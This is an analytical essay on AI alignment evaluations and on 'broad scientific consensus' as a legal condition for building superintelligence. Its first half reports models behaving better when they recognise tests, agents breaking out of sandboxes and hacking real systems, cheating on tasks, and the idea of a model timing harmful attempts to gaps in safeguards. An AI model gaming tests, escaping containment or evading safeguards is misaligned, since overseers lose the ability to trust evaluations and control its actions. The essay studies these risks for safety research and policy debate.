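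1. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as one in which the target model will soon be shut down unless it harms people.
2. The auditing agent plays out the scenario with the target model and tries to make it misbehave.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

By this measure, Anthropic's models improved substantially between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them.

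An audit score is a stand-in measure, like the heartbeat counts in the drug trials. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of human-made tests. By the rule of three, even a perfect score in 1,000 independent scenarios is consistent with a misbehaviour rate of up to 0.3%.

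Hubinger objects that researchers have fixed only the kinds of misbehaviour they could easily detect. In the misaligned models they caught, the bad intentions were usually explicit in the written reasoning. Training could remove this kind of misalignment and leave a better-hidden kind in place.

### If the model knows it is in a test

An audit is most misleading if the model recognises it as an audit. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share m of scenarios if it thought they were real. If it recognises a share a of them as tests and always behaves well in those, the misbehaviour rate that the auditors see is

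m × (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves 40% of the time except when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests, auditors will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. They would measure the same rate for a model that misbehaves 2% of the time and never recognises a test, so they can't tell the two models apart from their scores.

Leike's best guess was that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had only a minor effect on the improvement in 2025. Anthropic had found and removed training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The model then became less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If it had been behaving well mainly because it recognised tests, it should have behaved worse after the change.

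That evidence concerns a 2025 model, and later models are more aware of being tested. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic checked the model's internals for signs that it was treating a scenario as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

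A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Another contributor, peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line reduced the previous version's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task and one line that made the test especially obvious, so the exact numbers mean little. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is also a reason to be cautious about Mythos 5.2's scores.

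Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The line about measuring "agent behaviour" may have worked on Fable 5.2 because it hinted at the purpose.

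Subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot correct for evaluation awareness. Comparing test results with behavior in real use is a better check, but ordinary use contains few situations in which a model could gain much by misbehaving, and those situations matter most for assessing the risk of a takeover.

### From near zero to 39%, then to 3.1%

Leike's near-zero rate covered only one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic later tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the closed environment a model is supposed to work in. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

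The 39% does not contradict Leike, because the tests measured different things. But it shows that a near-zero rate of blackmail and similar behaviour was a poor predictor of whether a later model would stay within its limits.

The drop to 3.1% is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. If Mythos 5.2 were as willing to misbehave as Mythos 5, reaching 3.1% would require it to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests and behave well in all of them.

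I think most of the improvement is probably real. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a low misbehaviour rate, 3.3%, although only 36% of its audit transcripts showed signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. If the audit shares, 43% and 36%, also applied to the sandbox tests, and awareness always prevented misbehaviour, the rate without awareness would be about 5% for both models, still far below 39%. However, the audits used different scenarios, and Anthropic's method may miss some awareness.

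Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a safety case, a structured argument that the models are safe enough to use. One claim is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Four arguments support it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The report does not describe any single argument as making such misalignment more than "unlikely", so the claim that it is very unlikely depends on combining them.

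Combining arguments helps less if one mistake could undermine several of them. If models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, the current assessment could be wrong, and earlier models might have seemed aligned for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize when they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the break-in greatly increased public alarm. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. They seemed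 to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which fits Christiano's worry about models that learn to game the grading.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

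In another incident, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a British government test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, so a setup mistake can't explain the incident.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from this claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), reports that the company's head, Dario Amodei, accepted that the letter could have been handled better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models raised the company's rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents.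 NASA, by contrast, found reasons to keep flying when gas damaged the shuttle's O-rings. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for its November models, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agreed with it.

None of these incidents was an attempt to take over the world, and the Claude models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Optimists can also point to the lower rate for Mythos 5.2 as a sign that developers learn from failures. But developers have to find failures before they can learn from them, and Anthropic didn't find one of its four incidents until August, though it happened in January 2026, the month Leike published his essay. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained this incident.

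### AI systems that check one another's research

Leike plans to build a model that is as good as human experts at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, rather than have people align superintelligence directly. Experts could still check the model's work, because it would be working at their level in their own field. Leike argues that if humans can find out how to align superintelligence, such a model can too.

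Some evidence already supports the plan. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of the test transcripts. But Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one. He thinks researchers can work around this because they can measure results in many areas of alignment research.

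Hubinger supports the plan but doubts it can replace human work on the hardest problems. Developers would have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of those problems. They would also need enough expertise to judge its results, and a race between companies might leave too little time.

A commenter on Leike's essay objects that if copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. People also cannot simply check the fuzzy parts separately, because a model makes small judgements throughout a project, such as which results to plot and which patterns to pursue.

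Suppose an AI researcher makes a serious but subtle error in 10% of its studies, and each reviewer catches 80% of errors. With ten independent reviewers, almost no errors would survive. Now suppose that half the errors come from a blind spot that every copy of the model shares. No number of copies reviewing the work would catch those, so 5% of the studies would still be wrong. A single human reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would help more than adding copies.

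Nobody knows how large such blind spots are. Copies of a model do not always agree. In the HAWK project, one AI agent dismissed an idea that another then made work. Models from different companies may differ more, though they learn from much of the same human text. Agreement among AI reviewers matters less where an experiment or a computer-checked proof can settle the question. Their agreement would be least informative about whether a more capable model will stay aligned when nobody can check its work, which is the question people most want answered.

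Anthropic's search for further incidents shows that AI checking is useful but limited. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. No human team could have read so much, and finding the known incidents again shows that the search could detect incidents of that kind. But the company had also found the first three with an AI search, so finding them again is little evidence that the search would catch incidents Claude tends to overlook.

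The company's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A misaligned model would have a reason to endorse a report that called it safe, and an aligned model might endorse it too, so Claude's approval would be weak evidence. Specific criticisms would be more useful, because people could check them.

### What would separate the two sides

Another year of better audit scores would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect developers to keep removing the misbehaviour they can detect. The table lists observations on which the two sides' predictions differ more.

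| Observation | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers suppress a model's awareness of tests and repeat the audits | Misbehaviour stays rare | Misbehaviour rises sharply |
| Developers compare tests with real use, including situations with high stakes | Models behave at least as well in real use | Real use reveals serious misbehaviour that the tests missed |
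| Researchers train models on long tasks that reward gaining money and influence | The models stay honest and accept correction | The models seek power and behave well only to avoid correction |
| Weaker models supervise stronger ones on problems whose answers the researchers know | Supervision still works as the gap grows | Supervision fails once the gap is large enough |
| Researchers plant hidden flaws in alignment studies for AI reviewers to find | Reviewers find most flaws, and different models miss different ones | Reviewers all miss the same flaws |

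Hubinger thinks researchers can probably begin the third test now by studying models they deliberately make misaligned. If ordinary training on long tasks repeatedly produced models that sought power and hid it, that would be strong evidence against the claim that alignment happens by default. Finding no such models would be weaker evidence for the claim, because a model that had learned to hide its goals well enough would produce the same result.

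## "Broad scientific consensus" as a condition for building superintelligence

The dispute over whether alignment is nearly solved would have legal consequences if governments adopted the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. It calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Under this wording, a government could keep the prohibition even after scientists agreed, for example because the public still objected.

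### What the signers meant

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signers, along with five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Frank Wilczek, who helped review the safety of the RHIC collider, also signed. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted about 134,000 signatures. Most of the signers cannot be AI specialists, so the list shows that the demand for a prohibition is popular but doesn't show what experts think about alignment.

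Signers disagreed about whether the sentence called for a ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* is a debate between Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wants governments to regulate AI like medicines. A company would present quantitative evidence of benefits and harms, and independent scientists with no money at stake would decide whether to approve the system. This condition is much easier to meet than consensus, because a small panel could approve a system that most of the field considered dangerous.

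Tegmark says the statement is vague on purpose, to build political will before anyone drafts a law. He points out in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour".

People also signed for different reasons. According to Tegmark, military figures worried about losing control, Bannon about workers who would depend on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity. Proof that superintelligence is controllable would reassure the military figures but not necessarily the others.

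### From the statement to legislation

The clause reappears in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. It quotes the clause only among its findings, which give reasons for the law but impose no duties. The binding part would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions, including one law that expressly ended the moratorium. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and no increase in consumers' electricity bills. Only Congress could end the moratorium, and it would not need scientists' agreement to do so.

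In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. The bill drops the consensus condition, so no scientific finding would lift the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

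The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department, but the sponsors' summary does not say that the department must follow its advice, so the department might approve a system that the whole board thought unsafe.

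The bill also covers more systems than the statement, which concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill's definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Some of today's models might already qualify, depending on how a court read "broad".

The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Neither of Sanders's bills has become law.

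The most detailed plan for a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Inspectors would monitor any large concentration of AI chips.

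The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, reaching the same ability would take about 1/59,000 as much computation after ten years, so a limit on chips alone would not stay effective while the world waited for consensus.

The plan's conditions for lifting the restrictions remain open to debate. They may include "an established consensus" that alignment methods for superintelligence work, and an alignment field that has been solving related problems for years. This standard is stronger than the statement's condition because it requires a record of results as well as agreement. By the plan's own account, the political will for it does not yet exist.

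### What the clause would need

A government applying the clause would first have to decide whose consensus counts. Most AI researchers know little about alignment, and many alignment specialists entered the field because they were worried about AI. A workable list might include everyone who has published research on aligning, overseeing or securing advanced AI, plus company staff who do such work without publishing. The government should set the rules for the list before any company applies for permission, so that nobody can choose the experts after learning their answers.

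The experts would also need an exact claim to judge. Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", including through malicious use. As a first step, Tegmark would be happy for a company to show that its system will not overthrow the US government. A system that helped one person commit a murder would fail Bengio's standard but could still pass Tegmark's.

Judging whether "it will be done safely" is also difficult because it requires predicting how developers will behave. Modellers gave the polio vaccine withdrawal a 94% chance of success if countries followed the recommended response, but countries didn't follow it. Experts could likewise agree that a method works while doubting that a company racing its competitors would use it properly. A more precise claim would specify the system, its safeguards and its operator, and put the chance of the system escaping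 human control within ten years below, say, one in a million.

The condition would need to specify what percentage of experts counts as "broad". Scher and colleagues write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of their evidence is the 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Companies could follow these campaigners in using the phrase loosely, but to claim that a system is safe.

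A threshold of 95% would be clear, but nearly everyone would have to answer. If 97% of respondents agreed, at least 98% of the people on the list would have to respond to guarantee that 95% of the whole list agreed. An ordinary voluntary survey won't get that response rate. The law could count silence as disagreement, or require paying a randomly chosen sample enough that almost all of them take part.

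The organisation that measures agreement should have no stake in the answer. For example, the Future of Life Institute's own poll found that 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark announced that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race, including people with no opinion. Company surveys could exaggerate in the other direction. The poll's more relevant result is that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

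Finally, the law would need a way to withdraw permission. Experts can change their minds after an accident, but withdrawing permission from a superintelligence that has already escaped control would achieve nothing. Permission would therefore have to come in stages, each covering a limited increase in capability. It could expire after a year unless the experts renewed it. It could also end immediately after events named in advance, a kind of rule the polio campaign lacked when it withdrew the vaccine. One such event could be a model disabling its monitoring.

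### Would 95% agreement be enough?

Peter Vickers's criterion is that a claim will last if at least 95% of a large and diverse scientific community calls it a fact. He offers this as a sufficient sign of truth, and a true claim can fail it. Using the criterion in the clause would make agreement a necessary condition as well. A country that adopted the 95% threshold could prohibit a safe system for decades because 6% of experts were unconvinced.

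Scientific consensus on the safety of superintelligence also gives less assurance than consensus on a claim tested for decades, such as that smoking causes cancer. Work on aligning highly capable AI agents is only a few years old, so researchers have had little time to find mistakes.

Company researchers know the most capable systems best, but they have a financial interest in whether superintelligence is judged safe to build. The law could require 95% agreement among company researchers and, separately, among outside researchers. This would help if the outside researchers could test the same systems.

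The hardest problem is that the claim concerns a system nobody has built. Scientists sometimes treat predictions as facts, as astronomers do with the dates of next year's eclipses, because their theory has correctly predicted thousands of earlier ones. No comparable theory predicts how a model's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable. If researchers developed one, and it correctly predicted when several generations of models would misbehave, their agreement about the next generation would deserve far more trust.

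### Objections to the clause

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, has met the statement's two conditions. Probably few technologies had when people first used them. Tegmark answers that societies could learn from mistakes with fire and cars, but one mistake with a hydrogen bomb is too many. This justifies a stricter standard for superintelligence, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet the standard.

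Ball told critics that he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed this part was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Experts could eventually agree that this standard had been met, provided somebody first decides what level is acceptable. The public should make that decision, which is a good reason for the statement to include public consent as a separate condition.

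The condition might also be too easy to meet. Suppose 850 of the 1,000 experts on a list think a system is safe. Removing 106 of the 150 dissenters as unqualified would raise agreement from 85% to just over 95%. Adding 2,000 newly hired researchers who all agree would raise it to 95%. Neither change would require new evidence or anyone changing their mind. Fixed membership rules and anonymous answers make such manipulation harder, but a large company could still influence who enters the field over a decade.

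Ball worries that a regulator with power over AI would face demands to block useful systems to protect jobs, and that established industries would use it against competitors. He would not be concerned by a law requiring the US Supreme Court to vote only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he would not support it. His example is a good argument for asking experts one narrow question.

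Ball's strongest objection is that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a constrained setting. A prohibition would then need an exception for some approved group, giving it a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, since their conditions for lifting the restrictions may include a single development project under global monitoring. They reply that the current race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

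There is some precedent for judging a technology's safety before building it. Physicists showed that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air by assuming the worst wherever they lacked data. But they knew the laws governing how the air would gain and lose heat, whereas alignment researchers have no equally reliable laws for a model's goals and so need experiments. Approving small increases in capability one at a time would let them experiment without building a superintelligence first. This approach would fail if abilities jumped suddenly, or if a model behaved well in every test because it recognised the tests.

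### Conditions based on evidence

A law could require evidence of safety rather than agreement among experts. In a safety case, the developer states a claim about a particular use of a system, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests or analysis. Reviewers then look for gaps. For today's models, a developer can sometimes argue that the system is incapable of causing the harm. A developer couldn't argue this for superintelligence, and would have to show that the system won't try to cause harm, that safeguards would stop it if it did, or both.

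Dividing the claim into parts can make a strict limit easier to test. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in 10 million uses. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take 30 million uses without a failure. A developer could instead try to show that the model attempts something catastrophic in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, and that safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those attempts. That would take about 30,000 trials of the model and 3,000 of the safeguards, all without a failure.

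Multiplying the two rates is valid only if they are independent. A capable model might wait until it found a weakness in the safeguards before attempting something harmful. Almost every attempt would then succeed, and the risk could be close to 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. Reviewers would need evidence that the model could not time its attempts this way, which they could not get from the number of clean trials.

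Tegmark favours numerical limits and says that reactor builders must show a risk of meltdown below one in 10,000 years. American regulators use that figure for core damage, though as a goal rather than a legal limit. To set a numerical limit, people have to say how much risk they accept, which they can avoid by just calling something "safe". But core damage has occurred about once in 4,000 reactor-years worldwide, so calculating that plants meet the goal doesn't guarantee that they will.

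A regulator can base approval on a safety case, a numerical limit or an official's judgement alone. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes an earlier bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has been with a Senate committee since September 2025.

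| Condition | Who decides | What would permit development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The research community | Nearly all the relevant experts agree | Selection or pressure can produce agreement |
| Safety case | Reviewers | The developer's argument survives their criticism | One hidden flaw can undermine several parts |
| Numerical limit | Whoever sets the limit and checks the calculation | The estimated risk is low enough | The estimate can omit unknown dangers |
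| Regulator's approval | A government agency | The agency says yes | Politicians or companies can influence it |
| Permanent ban | The legislature | Repeal | It prohibits safe systems too |

A law could combine several of these conditions. A regulator might require a safety case that meets a numerical limit, publish as much of it as security allows, and then survey experts who had read the full version. The survey would act as a check on the regulator, since widespread disagreement would delay approval. This seems better than relying on consensus alone, because the experts would be judging the same claim from the same evidence.

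### Who has to prove what

Demands for evidence can also delay rules that people need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to neglect some risks. It points out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries protected themselves by calling for more evidence. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but it took about eighty years for anything like a scientific consensus to emerge, and a government that required consensus would not have acted during that time.

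Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Mandatory testing would do this even if officials had no power to block a model, because it would produce evidence that companies might not otherwise collect or share.

Their warning does not count against the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for consensus before companies build superintelligence, not before governments regulate it. When experts disagree, the statement's rule stops development, while a rule that requires consensus before regulating lets it continue. The same survey of experts could therefore lead to opposite policies, depending on who has the burden of proof. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, and they failed to persuade managers to delay it.

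Tegmark puts the burden of proof on companies and cites thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly says it harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The true history supports his case better. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

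Ball puts the burden on those who want new rules. He expects standards to develop as they usually have in the United States, with people using a technology, suing over the harm it causes and gradually agreeing on what is safe. But he accepts that lawsuits work badly for the largest risks, since a company that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage.

Much of their disagreement comes from how likely they think a catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence remains unregulated. Ball put the chance of a takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot. If wrongly building superintelligence would be 999 times as bad as wrongly delaying it, building it is worth the risk only when the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. Building would be justified at Ball's figure but not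 at the median AI researcher's 5%, which is 50 times the threshold. Ball could reply that the calculation understates the harm of delay, which might hold back medicines that would have saved many lives and give governments dangerous new powers.

Ball has changed his mind about regulation before. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks because he wasn't convinced that the next models could help with biological or cyber attacks. Later that year OpenAI released o1, which reasoned step by step and did much better at biology and hacking, and he went on to support a narrower law. Waiting for evidence worked in that case because the evidence arrived before the harm, but the first convincing evidence that superintelligence is dangerous might be a system that nobody can switch off.
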